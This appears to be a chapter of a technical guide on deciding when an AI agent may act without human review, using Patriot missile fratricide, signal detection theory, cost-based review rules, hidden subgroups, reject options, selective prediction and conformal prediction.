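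Several of the same faults occurred together again on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after its crew mistook the jet for a Houthi cruise missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* summarises the Navy's investigation, which found that the watch team didn't know about IFF failures, that data links were degraded, and that the ship had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with its strike group. The investigators held the captain responsible for the decision to fire, so requiring a human decision does not by itself prevent this kind of error.

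### Two readings of the same record

Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 2003, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (individual flights). The Defense Science Board called this a 4,000-to-1 ratio of friends to enemies. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports six other Iraqi missiles that Patriot crews let pass because of where they were going to land. Including those, there were still more than 2,700 friendly sorties for every missile.

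The results look very different depending on the denominator:

| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Iraqi missiles engaged and destroyed | 9 of 9 |
| Friendly sorties shot down | 2 of 41,000 (0.005%) |
| Engagements that hit friends | 2 of 11 (18%) |

The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) opens with the figure in the first row. The second row looks even better if errors are counted per possible observation of a friendly aircraft. About 60 Patriot units were deployed, and each could observe the same aircraft, so the Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations in the millions. Two errors in several million observations is fewer than one in a million. Scharre sets this rate beside the 18%, which Hawley's 2007 study calls unacceptable, and both figures are correct.

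Permission to fire should be based on the 18% error rate. The permission matters only once the system has classified something as hostile, so the relevant rate is how often that classification is wrong. Nearly all of the millions of observations were of aircraft that Patriot never identified as targets, and including them lowers the error rate without making any launch safer. The rate per sortie is useful for other purposes, such as telling pilots how much risk they face or estimating how many aircraft a campaign will lose.

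The 18% figure is imprecise because it is based on only eleven engagements, and it combines two different classifications. Ten of the engagements were against supposed ballistic missiles, and one of those was wrong. The only supposed anti-radiation missile that Patriot engaged was the Tornado. If the Army had required separate permission to fire for each classification, it would have had no successful engagement in the war to support firing at anti-radiation missiles.

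The 18% probably also understates how often the computer was wrong, because it counts only the tracks that crews or the system itself fired on. Riggs, relying partly on unnamed Army sources, reports hundreds of false missile tracks during the deployment. On the day after White's death, one battery's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The crew had authority to fire, but no longer trusted the display and did nothing. No public source gives a full count of false tracks, but if there were even 100, most of the tracks labeled as ballistic missiles on Patriot screens were false. An army deciding whether to let the system fire without human review would need to know how often those labels were wrong before crews screened any out.

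Patriot had only nine real missiles to shoot at, so for 99% of its engagements to be correct, it could have shot down no more than about one friendly aircraft per 450,000 sorties. It actually shot down one per 20,500. That rate might have been good enough in a much heavier attack. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles at defended areas and Patriot had engaged them all while still shooting down two friendly aircraft, only 0.2% of its engagements would have been mistakes.

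The Defense Science Board made a similar point without the arithmetic. It thought Patriot's largely automatic operation would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to the war Patriot actually fought. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support them. Hawley also accepts a high level of automation against a mass attack, when people could not keep up. A permission could likewise allow automatic fire only when commanders expect many missiles and few friendly aircraft.

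After the second loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that waiting for approval is often too slow against a ballistic missile. No more ballistic missiles arrived, so the restriction was never tested.

More operator control would have helped only if operators had the time and information to disagree with the computer's classification. The crew that shot down the Tornado had control, but they saw a missile symbol, got no IFF reply and had a minute to decide. On the night of the second loss, according to Riggs's sources, another battery about 100 miles further south was ordered to launch at White's companion aircraft, which the display had also begun to show as a ballistic missile. That crew had more time to examine the flight data and did not fire.

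## How the costs of errors set the threshold for acting alone

Base rates determine how often a "yes" will be wrong. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An army might tolerate Patriot's 18% if every missile it stopped carried a nuclear warhead, but not if the missiles carried ordinary explosives. Signal detection theory has a formula for this trade-off, and similar reasoning gives a simple rule for when a person should check an agent's work.

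### Where to put the criterion

Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived the formula in 1954 to detect electronic signals, and Green and Swets explained it to psychologists in a 1966 textbook. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) recommends it for medical tests and safety inspections.

The formula uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a piece of evidence is when the answer is yes than when it is no. Suppose the shop's agent, watching for stolen accounts, sees a login from a new country just after a password reset. If 8% of thieves' logins look like that and 0.2% of customers' logins do, the likelihood ratio is 40. The agent does best by freezing the account whenever the ratio exceeds a fixed value, β:

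β = [P(noise) ÷ P(signal)] × [(value of correct rejection + cost of false alarm) ÷ (value of hit + cost of miss)]

"Signal" means that a thief is present, and "noise" that the login is genuine. The first fraction is therefore the odds against a thief before the agent sees any evidence. The second compares the stakes. Its top half is what the shop loses by freezing out a customer instead of leaving the account alone, and its bottom half is what it loses by letting in a thief instead of stopping one. Costs are positive numbers here. (The same money shouldn't go in twice. If a hit is good only because it avoids a $500 loss, the shop can enter $500 as the value of the hit or as the cost of the miss.)

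The derivation, which Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives in full, is short. Freezing the account is the better choice when

P(thief, given the evidence) × (value of hit + cost of miss) > P(customer, given the evidence) × (value of correct rejection + cost of false alarm)

Rearranging this gives the minimum odds of a thief at which freezing is worthwhile. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a thief after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Dividing both sides by the odds before the evidence leaves the likelihood ratio on the left and β on the right.

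Now suppose the agent's sensitivity (d′) is 3, one login in 100 is by a thief, and the two mistakes cost the same. β is then 99. Landy gives the criterion's position as d′/2 + (ln β)/d′, in standard deviations from the centre of the customers' curve, which here is 1.5 + 4.6/3, or about 3.03. The centre of the thieves' curve is at 3, so slightly fewer than half of the thieves fall beyond the criterion. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, β falls to 0.99 and the criterion moves to about 1.5. Over 100,000 logins, the two settings give:

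| | Equal costs (β = 99) | A miss costs 100 times as much (β ≈ 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves caught, out of 1,000 | 487 (49%) | 934 (93%) |
| Customers frozen out, out of 99,000 | 120 (0.1%) | 6,660 (7%) |
| Share of freezes that are right | 80% | 12% |
| Total errors | 633 | about 6,730 |

The lenient setting makes more than ten times as many errors as the strict one, but it is much better if a miss is 100 times worse than a false alarm. In that case, its errors do as much harm as about 13,300 false alarms, compared with 51,400 for the strict setting.

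The costs of errors and the base rate often favour opposite criteria. Landy gives the example of airport baggage screening, where a miss could let a bomb onto a plane and a false alarm only delays a passenger. The costs favour a lenient criterion, but bombs are so rare that the base rate favours a strict one. According to Landy, people are poor at finding the best criterion when one class is rare, which is a good reason to calculate it.

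Organisations also leave thresholds in place after the costs of errors have changed. Swets and colleagues describe early HIV blood tests whose manufacturers had set the thresholds for screening donated blood, where a false alarm means discarding a pint. Nobody changed them when clinics began using the tests to diagnose people. The thresholds also stayed the same for groups with very different infection rates, from an estimated 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If the costs of errors were the same for every group, the best β would range from about 3,000 for the donors to nearly 1 for the clinic visitors.

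If nobody sets a threshold, people choose their own. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to find the cracks, 121 using ultrasound and 133 using a method called eddy current. False-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. Accuracy also varied from base to base, but Swets and colleagues saw no sign that anyone controlled how much evidence a technician needed before reporting a crack.

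### When a check is worth its price

β determines when the agent should answer yes, while a permission determines whether anyone looks at the answer before the agent acts on it. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described an early program that made both choices. LookOut read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability and the expected costs and benefits, it opened the calendar, asked the user first, or did nothing.

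Asking costs something too, if only a person's time. For a given category, let p be the agent's error rate, L the average loss from an error, r the cost of one review, and q the residual error rate, which is the share of cases still wrong after review. The expected costs per case are:

acting alone: pL

acting after review: r + qL

Acting alone is cheaper when pL < r + qL, or

**(p − q)L < r**

The left side is what a review saves, and the right side is what the review costs. The base rate has no separate term because p, the share of the agent's answers that are wrong, already depends on it.

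*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives the same condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements. No single confidence threshold therefore suits every field in a document, because a missing minus sign does far more damage than a wrong letter in a description.

### The three shop tasks

Suppose the shop has replaced the agent from the first section with a better one, which is wrong on 2% of order questions, 1% of refunds and 0.5% of account deletions. A review costs $1.50 and catches two thirds of errors, so q is a third of p. (All of these figures are invented.)

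| Task | Error rate (p) | Loss per error (L) | Expected loss if the agent acts alone (pL) | Saved by a $1.50 review, (p − q)L | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order questions | 2% | $5 | $0.10 | $0.07 | Act alone |
| Refunds | 1% | $80 | $0.80 | $0.53 | Act alone |
| Account deletions | 0.5% | $2,000 | $10.00 | $6.67 | Review |

Only deletions need a review, although they have the lowest error rate. If the shop chose what to review by error rate alone, it would review only order questions, which the agent gets wrong most often. It would then spend $13,500 a month checking 9,000 answers and save $600.

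The rule also gives the error rate at which each permission would change. The agent could delete accounts alone once its error rate fell below about 0.11%, or one in 890. A later section covers how much testing it takes to establish a rate that low. Refunds would need review if their error rate rose above 2.8%, so the old agent, at 7%, needed a clerk's approval.

For order questions, the calculated limit is 45%, which is far too high. If the agent misinformed nearly half of the customers it answered, the shop would soon lose them, and the loss per error would be more than $5. L is an estimate for error rates near the present one, and the shop shouldn't use it for much higher rates.

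The rule can go wrong more seriously when the review is bad, because it compares only two options: reviewing the agent's deletions and letting it act alone. Suppose the clerks catch only a tenth of the wrong deletions. A review then saves $1 and costs $1.50, so the rule favors letting the agent delete accounts alone, at an expected loss of $10 each. The calculation shows only that this review is a waste of money. The shop has other options, including having its staff do the whole job.

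Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed an expected-value test for choosing between a person and a machine, using each one's misses and false alarms, the costs and benefits of the outcomes, and the base rate of failures. The shop can use a simpler version that compares the total cost per deletion. If a clerk can delete an account from scratch for $6 and gets 0.1% wrong, the total is $8, including the expected cost of errors. That is less than the $10 for the new agent acting alone, but more than the $4.83 for the new agent with a good review. The old agent got 20% of deletions wrong, so each deletion would have cost about $135 even with a good review, and the shop was right to leave deletions to its staff.

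As another safeguard, Lonkar's framework sets a maximum error rate for each critical item, such as an amount, its sign or an account number. Software that exceeds any of these limits can't process documents automatically, even if it does well on everything else and reviewing its work would bring little benefit.

### Cheaper and dearer reviews

The $1.50 depends on how closely a reviewer looks at a case. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written drafts in 540 separate sessions. In the prompt, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each error that got through counted as 10 hours. A full check came to 27 minutes, so it was better than no check only if more than 4.5% of drafts were faulty (27 ÷ 600).

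When the stated rate was 5%, 54% of the reviews checked every line. A single lookup would have been better than a full check or no check. In a separate test, one lookup caught 32% of faulty drafts, which brings the expected time lost to about 23 minutes, compared with 27 for a full check and 30 for none. The 32% comes from only 25 drafts, so the exact saving is uncertain.

The shop could do something similar with refunds. A full review costs more than it saves, but if a clerk could glance at the tracking record for 20 cents and catch a third of the errors, the glance would save 27 cents.

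Reviews also cost more when reviewers are busy, because time spent on one case delays the others. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this as a congestion cost. As that cost rises, review is worthwhile only at a higher risk of error, and the drafts that still qualify get less attention. This makes sense if the number of reviewers can't change, but it means the least checking happens on the busiest days. The shop's deletions would no longer be worth reviewing if the real cost of a clerk's time passed $6.67 per case. The shop should hire another clerk or slow the agent down before then.

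### Losses that an average conceals

The rule treats L as an average, which describes some losses poorly, including permanent ones. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), on the design of software built around agents, gives irreversible actions as a reason to pause for human review. An operator can enter a larger L for a permanent loss, but the estimate may be wrong, and nobody can restore a destroyed account after discovering that it was worth far more than $2,000.

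Making the action reversible is often the better solution. Suppose the shop keeps deleted accounts for 30 days, and 95% of customers who lose one by mistake notice in time and get it back, at a cost of $20. The average loss falls from $2,000 to $119. A review would then save only 40 cents, so the agent could delete accounts alone. Horvitz similarly advises designing automated services so that a poor guess does little harm. This solution is not available for actions that cannot be undone, such as hitting an aircraft with a missile.

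Correlated errors can cause a ruinous loss even when the average loss is low. An agent that gets 1% of 900 monthly refunds wrong at random makes about nine mistakes a month, costing $720. Another agent might make no mistakes in 99 months out of 100, then misread a new returns policy and get all 900 refunds wrong in the remaining month. Its average loss is also $720 a month, but it loses the full $72,000 in one month, which might close the shop. The permission rule treats both agents the same. An operator who couldn't survive the bad month also needs a limit on the worst case, such as an automatic pause when a day's refunds look very different from normal.

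Correlated errors also weaken review. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) models groups in which, with some probability, the agent proposing an answer and the agents reviewing it all make the same mistake. If a shop uses a second copy of its agent as the reviewer, q could be almost as high as p.

Errors can also compound, because one unreviewed action may be the starting point for the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, models this by making the harm per action grow with the share of actions that nobody reviews. In its model, reviewing only some actions can be the cheapest policy when errors compound, whereas without compounding it is always cheapest to review all or none. At the book's illustrative rate of compounding, the agent should take 78% of its actions alone if the basic harm per unreviewed action is 30% of the cost of a review, and 8%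 if the harm is 80% of that cost. The book notes that nobody has measured these quantities in a real deployment, so the percentages only illustrate the direction of the effect.

### Whose losses, and at what price

The person who sets an agent's permissions may not pay for its errors. Suppose the agent has an error rate of 0.5% when deleting accounts, and each wrongful deletion costs the shop $200 in lost sales and the customer $1,800 in lost records. If the shop counts only its own loss, a review saves an average of 67 cents, which is less than the review costs, so the agent deletes accounts alone. If the shop counts both losses, a review saves $6.67, which is more than it costs, so the agent needs a review. The same error rate therefore supports either permission, depending on whose losses the shop counts.

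A correct calculation counts every loss, whoever bears it, but a shop has little reason to include the $1,800 unless liability law, a regulator or angry customers make that loss matter to the shop. The *Data Governance* textbook calls this an externality of action, meaning harm from an agent's actions to people who had no part in the decision to delegate.

People who agree to count all the losses may still disagree about how large they are. Swets and colleagues cite a survey of medical directors at AIDS counselling and testing centres. A quarter of the directors would talk to a patient about reduced life expectancy once the probability of infection passed 15%, while half would wait until it reached at least 95%. These were specialists considering the same disease, and better data on the test's accuracy wouldn't have settled their disagreement.

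Philosophers of science have argued about a general version of this problem since the 1950s. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) starts from Richard Rudner's argument that scientists can't avoid value judgments when they accept a hypothesis, because how sure they need to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought, for example, that declaring a drug free of a lethal ingredient takes more evidence than declaring a batch of belt buckles sound. On this view, the decision to let an AI act alone is partly a moral judgment, and the operator can't present it as a purely technical finding.

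Swets and colleagues argue that any threshold implies some balance of costs and benefits, even if people decline to put prices on errors, and that stating this balance lets others criticise and improve it. Kaivanto and Steel show how to work backwards from a threshold to the costs it implies. If the shop refused to price a wrongful deletion but required an error rate below 0.01% before the agent could act alone, it would in effect be pricing the error at $22,500. The shop's managers may not believe in that figure, since people also choose thresholds out of convenience or inertia, as Kaivanto and Steel note. But once the figure is stated, the managers can accept or reject it.

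A disagreement about costs may also leave the permission unchanged. With the error rates in the table, a review is worth its cost if a mistake costs more than $112.50 for an order question, $225 for a refund or $450 for a deletion. One manager might put the cost of a wrongful deletion at $500 and another at $10,000, but both estimates would justify a review. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) similarly recommends scoring classifiers by averaging over the range of thresholds that people consider reasonable. If the estimates for a deletion ran from $100 to $2,000, they would fall on both sides of the $450 threshold, and someone with the authority would have to decide whether to require a review.

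Where human lives are at stake, an operator can use economists' survey-based estimates of the money value of things nobody sells, such as a year of healthy life. The operator can instead set a limit on one error rate and reduce the other as far as possible. For example, Swets and colleagues describe setting the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, then catching as many positives as possible within it. The operator then doesn't have to state a money value, although the chosen limit still implies one.

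### Decisions kept for people

Some objections, like McDaniel's about responsibility for firing weapons, would remain even if everyone agreed on how serious each kind of error is. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, reflects a similar concern. It restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, with exceptions such as explicit consent.

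Raising L can't account for this objection, because L is multiplied by an error rate, so its effect disappears as the agent approaches perfection, however large L is. The objection applies to correct decisions too. Someone refused a loan may be owed a person who will hear their case and answer for the outcome, even if the refusal was right. To include this in the rule, the operator would need to add a separate cost, d, for every unreviewed decision. Acting alone would then have the lower expected cost only when (p − q)L + d < r. If d is larger than r, a useful review is always worthwhile, even with a perfect agent.

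The *Data Governance* textbook instead treats legal requirements as fixed limits and applies the cost calculation only to what they leave open. The cost of each limit can then be calculated. If the shop required a clerk to approve every refund on principle, it would spend $1,350 a month on reviews that saved $480, a net cost of $870 a month. Some people would think the requirement was worth that much, while others would prefer lower prices.

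Requiring human approval can hurt the people it is meant to protect, as the Air Force's restriction on Patriot might have done in a missile attack. Where a person is slower or less accurate than the machine, someone may die as a result. Reserving the decision for a person on principle can be worth that risk only if the person is able to exercise judgment, which the crew that shot down the Tornado had little chance to do. An operator who reserves a decision for a person therefore also has to give that person the time, information and authority to refuse, all of which add to r.

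## How to draw the categories, and when to use confidence in each case instead

The cost rule assigns one error rate and one loss per error to a whole category, which is safe only if the cases in it are similar. If they aren't, the category's average is misleading in the same way as the average for the whole agent.

### What makes a category usable

The system has to be able to recognise which tasks belong to a category before it acts. It can do this for "refund requests" but not for "fraudulent refund requests", because working out which requests are fraudulent is part of the job. A shop can often use something its records already show instead, such as requests from accounts less than a week old.

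The members also need similar error rates. Suppose the shop's improved agent struggles with orders that customers paid for partly with a gift card:

| | Refunds a month | Error rate | Wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid partly with a gift card | 90 | 9% | 8.1 |
| All others | 810 | 0.1% | 0.8 |
| Total | 900 | 1% | 8.9 |

The overall error rate is still 1%, well below the 2.8% at which refunds would need a review, so the rule lets the agent pay all of them alone. But gift-card refunds, a tenth of the total, produce nine tenths of the errors. If a clerk reviewed only those, the shop would spend $135 a month and save $432. Reviewing all 900 refunds would cost $1,350 and save $475.

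The cost of an error should be similar across the category too. The shop's figure of $2,000 for a wrongful deletion might be an average of two kinds of account. Perhaps nine in ten are nearly empty, and losing one costs $50, while the others hold years of records and cost $19,550 each. At an error rate of 0.5%, a review saves an average of 17 cents for a nearly empty account and $65 for a full one. The shop should split the category and let the agent delete nearly empty accounts without review.

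### Subgroups that nobody labelled

The shop can separate gift-card refunds because its records show how customers paid, but some subgroups appear in no record. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition. The model had apparently learned, in part, to recognise the drain.

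Four in five of the collapsed lungs in the test set had already been treated with a drain. The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for lungs with a drain and 0.77 for lungs without. The model did worst on the patients without a drain, for whom a miss was most dangerous because an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

A second model, for hip fractures, caught 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90% of the 38 that a radiologist had classed as subtle. The 90% is a rough estimate because it rests on about four misses. Subtle fractures would also make a poor category, because a fracture has to be found before anyone can class it as subtle. A program could, however, check for a chest drain and send every X-ray without one to a radiologist.

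Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for hidden subgroups. Experts can list the important ones in advance and label the test cases, which misses any subgroup they don't think of. Someone can read through the errors and look for a pattern, as the radiologist did. Or a program can group cases that the model represents similarly and compare the groups' error rates. This automatic grouping worked fairly well on the chest X-rays. In the high-error group, 17% of the collapsed lungs had drains, against 84% in the low-error group. On X-rays of arms and legs, it barely separated the known subgroups. A likely reason, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), is that training pushes a network to ignore incidental features of an image, which leaves the grouping program little information about them.

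The easiest way for the shop to start is to read the errors. Eight of the nine wrong refunds each month involve a gift card, and a clerk would probably notice that. The shop can't keep splitting categories forever, though, because each new one needs enough test cases of its own.

### Sorting errors

Whatever sorts cases into categories can make mistakes. A case wrongly placed in a trusted category receives a permission it shouldn't have. For example, the Patriot missile system's definition of an anti-radiation missile was so broad that it included a Tornado jet coming in to land.

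Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured how often this happens when a language model does the sorting. Claude Sonnet 5 read the name, description and input format of each of an agent's software tools and labelled what the tool could do, such as spend money, send messages or delete things. The user's rule for that kind of action ("allow", "ask" or "never") then applied to the tool. Three people labelled 120 tools by hand for comparison.

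With simulated "never" rules, the sorter failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to a blocked category, and stopped 4% of those that didn't. Sending low-confidence labels to the user changed these figures to 11% and 7%, so most of the dangerous mistakes were made with high confidence. Yan also ran the sorter ten times on ten difficult tools. Five got different action labels between runs, while ten clear-cut tools always got the same ones. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools in the test, so a typical set should give better results. The test didn't include descriptions written to mislead the sorter, which could give much worse results.

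Splitting a category can make sorting harder. *Jev-Guard* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' actions against an editable policy, gives an example. A model correctly labelled reading a password file as "credential access". After an edit split that category into password files and API tokens (keys that let one program use another), the model labelled the same action benign. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

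To work out what sorting errors cost, let m be the share of cases in a trusted category that don't belong there. The expected loss per case when the agent acts alone is then

(1 − m) × p₁L₁ + m × p₂L₂

where p₁ and L₁ are the error rate and the loss per error for cases that belong in the category, and p₂ and L₂ are the same for cases that don't.

Suppose the shop now lets the agent delete nearly empty accounts without review. Out of 100 deletions a month, 90 involve nearly empty accounts and 10 involve full ones, and the sorter mistakes one of the full accounts for a nearly empty one. The 90 nearly empty accounts carry a total expected loss of $22.50, and the misplaced one carries $97.75, which raises the category's average from 25 cents to $1.32. A $1.50 review would save only 88 cents per case, so the agent can keep its permission. If the sorter misplaced two full accounts, the average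 would be $2.37 and a review would save $1.58, so every deletion in the category would need review. The agent's error rate is 0.5% in all these cases, so an operator who watched only that figure would miss the change.

The operator can estimate m by taking a random sample from the trusted category and having a person check where each case belongs. If misplaced cases are rare, it is quicker to collect known risky cases, count how many the sorter puts in the trusted category, and adjust for how common risky cases are. This adjustment can matter as much as it did for the frozen accounts.

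When the shop tests its agent on cases sorted by hand, it has to add the sorting errors to the result. It can avoid this by running the test cases through its own sorter first and having a checker count any action taken in the wrong category as an error. It can reduce sorting errors by defining categories with facts that ordinary software can check, such as the size of a refund or the number of orders on an account. If a request fits several categories, the strictest permission should apply, as it does in Yan's system. The customer who wanted a refund and a closed account in one message would then have to wait for a clerk.

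### Chow's reject rule

Granting permission by category ignores everything else about a case, even when the agent has relevant information, such as that a parcel's tracking record is missing. The alternative is to estimate the chance of an error in each case and let the agent act only when that chance is low enough.

The classic rule for doing so comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which deals with pattern-recognition systems. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give a general version:

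1. Estimate the probability of each true class, given everything known about the case.
2. Use these probabilities to work out the expected loss from each possible answer, and pick the answer with the lowest.
3. Give that answer if its expected loss is below the cost of declining. Otherwise decline.

If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for declining, a system choosing between yes and no should answer yes when the probability of yes is above 80%, answer no when it is below 20%, and decline in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), which uses this example, points out that the system doesn't need an exact probability. To answer yes, it only has to establish that the probability is above 80%, whether the true figure is 88% or 96%.

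For the shop, this is the same comparison as (p − q)L < r, except that p is estimated for one request instead of a whole category. The agent should issue a refund on its own when its chance of being wrong is below 2.8%. Permission by category is the special case in which every request in the category gets the same estimate.

An operator who can't put a number on the harm of declining a case can instead set a maximum error rate and have the system answer as many cases as possible within it, or set the share of cases to answer and have the system minimise errors. Franc and colleagues proved that all of these aims lead to the same strategy, which is to answer the cases with an expected loss below some cut-off and decline the rest.

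The strategy depends on good probability estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which is a partial return to using categories.

### Selective prediction

Language model researchers usually call this approach selective prediction. They describe a system by its coverage (the share of cases it answers) and its risk (the share of those answers that are wrong). Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence scores are any good, also lowers risk. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve.

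A model's error rate on the questions it answers and its coverage, the share of questions it answers, mean little separately. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and the other answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first has the lower error rate, but the second might do just as well if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. A fair comparison therefore uses the same coverage for both models.

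Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested selective prediction with Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model. The model wrote short answers to factual questions, and a second version, trained on 8,000 of these answers marked right or wrong, scored them. The researchers used 500 further questions to convert the scores into probabilities, and the system gave an answer only if the probability that it was right exceeded a threshold. They compared this with a simpler filter, in which they asked the original model whether its answer was true.

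On 2,000 TriviaQA quiz questions, the trained scorer raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered risk from 23.0% to 14.5%, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%. At the 85% threshold, the simple filter released only two answers. The trained scorer released about a fifth of all answers, and 11.3% of those were wrong, which is within the 15% error rate that the threshold implies.

Terven and colleagues then used the same scorer, without recalibrating it, on 500 questions from another dataset, NQ-Open. At the 85% threshold, the system answered only 4.3% of the questions and got 33.8% of those wrong, more than twice the error rate the threshold implies. Across both thresholds, it scored worse than if it had never answered. The automatic grading marked some valid answers wrong, but correcting the answers that a person had checked didn't bring the score above zero.

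Confidence is harder to estimate for agents, because a single step can look fine in a task that ends badly. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that an agent's confidence should be its probability of completing the whole task, since many different steps may be reasonable along the way. Agents were bad at estimating this in early 2026. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents built on GPT, Gemini and Claude models estimated whether finished attempts at 100 difficult coding tasks had succeeded. The average estimate was 73% for GPT, where the real success rate was 35%, 77% for Gemini, where it was 22%, and 61% for Claude, where it was 27%. Prompting the agents to look for faults helped, but they still gave 45% of the failed attempts at least a 70% chance of success. Newer models may be better calibrated, but an operator would have to test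 that on its own tasks before letting the agent decide when to ask.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty each time the agent declines a case, but a case that is hard for the agent may be hard for the clerk too. Learning to defer accounts for this by estimating how likely each of them is to be right. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) shows that when all errors are equally bad and review carries no penalty, the best rule is to hand over a case if the person is more likely than the agent to get it right. If the agent is 70% likely to be right about a garbled request and a clerk is 60% likely, the agent should keep the request even though it is unsure.

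Estimating the person's accuracy requires data on that person, and their accuracy can change over time. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou and Wynn (2026) note that most methods assume the person's reliability is constant, and they propose one that tracks the person's recent results to account for factors such as fatigue.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, also count the congestion cost of sending cases to busy reviewers. Their system can measure confidence by having a model answer a question several times and counting how many answers agree. It starts without knowing how accurate the model is at each level of agreement, then works as follows:

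1. For each level, it calculates a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy from the reviews completed so far.
2. It compares the expected cost of an error with the cost of a review, including the delay that one more case adds to the queue.
3. It defers if the error would cost more, and updates its estimate when the reviewer's answer comes back.

The system is designed to be pessimistic because it gets no feedback on the answers it accepts. If it overestimated accuracy at some level of agreement, it would stop sending those cases to reviewers, and the error would go undetected. An organization that grants autonomy by category needs to audit a sample of the accepted work for the same reason.

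The researchers proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the total extra loss from having to learn grows no faster than the square root of the number of questions. When the number of questions quadruples, the bound on the extra loss per question therefore roughly halves. Their proof assumes that reviewers are always right, but most clerks make some mistakes.

### Conformal prediction, class by class

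Class-conditional conformal prediction combines confidence with categories. It uses the model's confidence in each case, but sets a separate threshold for every true class. Its output is a set of possible answers. The method works with almost any classifier and, as Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, goes like this:

1. Choose an acceptable miss rate, α. Collect cases with known answers that played no part in training, and separate them by true class.
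2. Give each case a score for how badly the right answer fits, such as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to it.
3. In a class with n cases, rank the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. With 200 undue refunds and an α of 5%, this is the 191st.
4. For a new case, keep every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold for that class.

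The shop could let the agent act when exactly one answer is left, and send the case to a clerk otherwise.

For every class, the set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. A single threshold for all classes gives this guarantee only on average. Ding and colleagues used a single threshold with a 90% target on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. The sets included the right label 89.8% of the time overall, but 99.2% of the time for flamingos and 50.8% for water jugs.

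The guarantee applies within each true class, so it isn't a predictive value. With an α of 5%, far more than 5% of the shop's refusals could be wrong, because most of the refunds requested are due. An operator who wants to know how often a lone answer is right has to measure that rate or calculate it from the base rate.

The method also assumes that the calibration cases and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. When each class has its own threshold, this has to hold only within each class. The guarantee therefore still holds if only the base rate changes, but not if a new kind of undue refund appears.

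Small classes are the main practical difficulty. If a class has fewer than 1/α − 1 calibration cases, its threshold is infinite and every prediction set includes that class. The minimum is 9 cases at an α of 10% and 99 at 1%. Below it, the agent could never rule out the rare class and would keep sending cases to a clerk. A few more cases make the threshold finite but unreliable, because the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. With ten cases and a target of 90%, there is an 11% chance that the real figure is below 80%. Ding and colleagues suggest pooling classes with similar scores, which gives steadier thresholds but guarantees the target only for each pool. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) still warns that classes with little data can produce large, uninformative sets.

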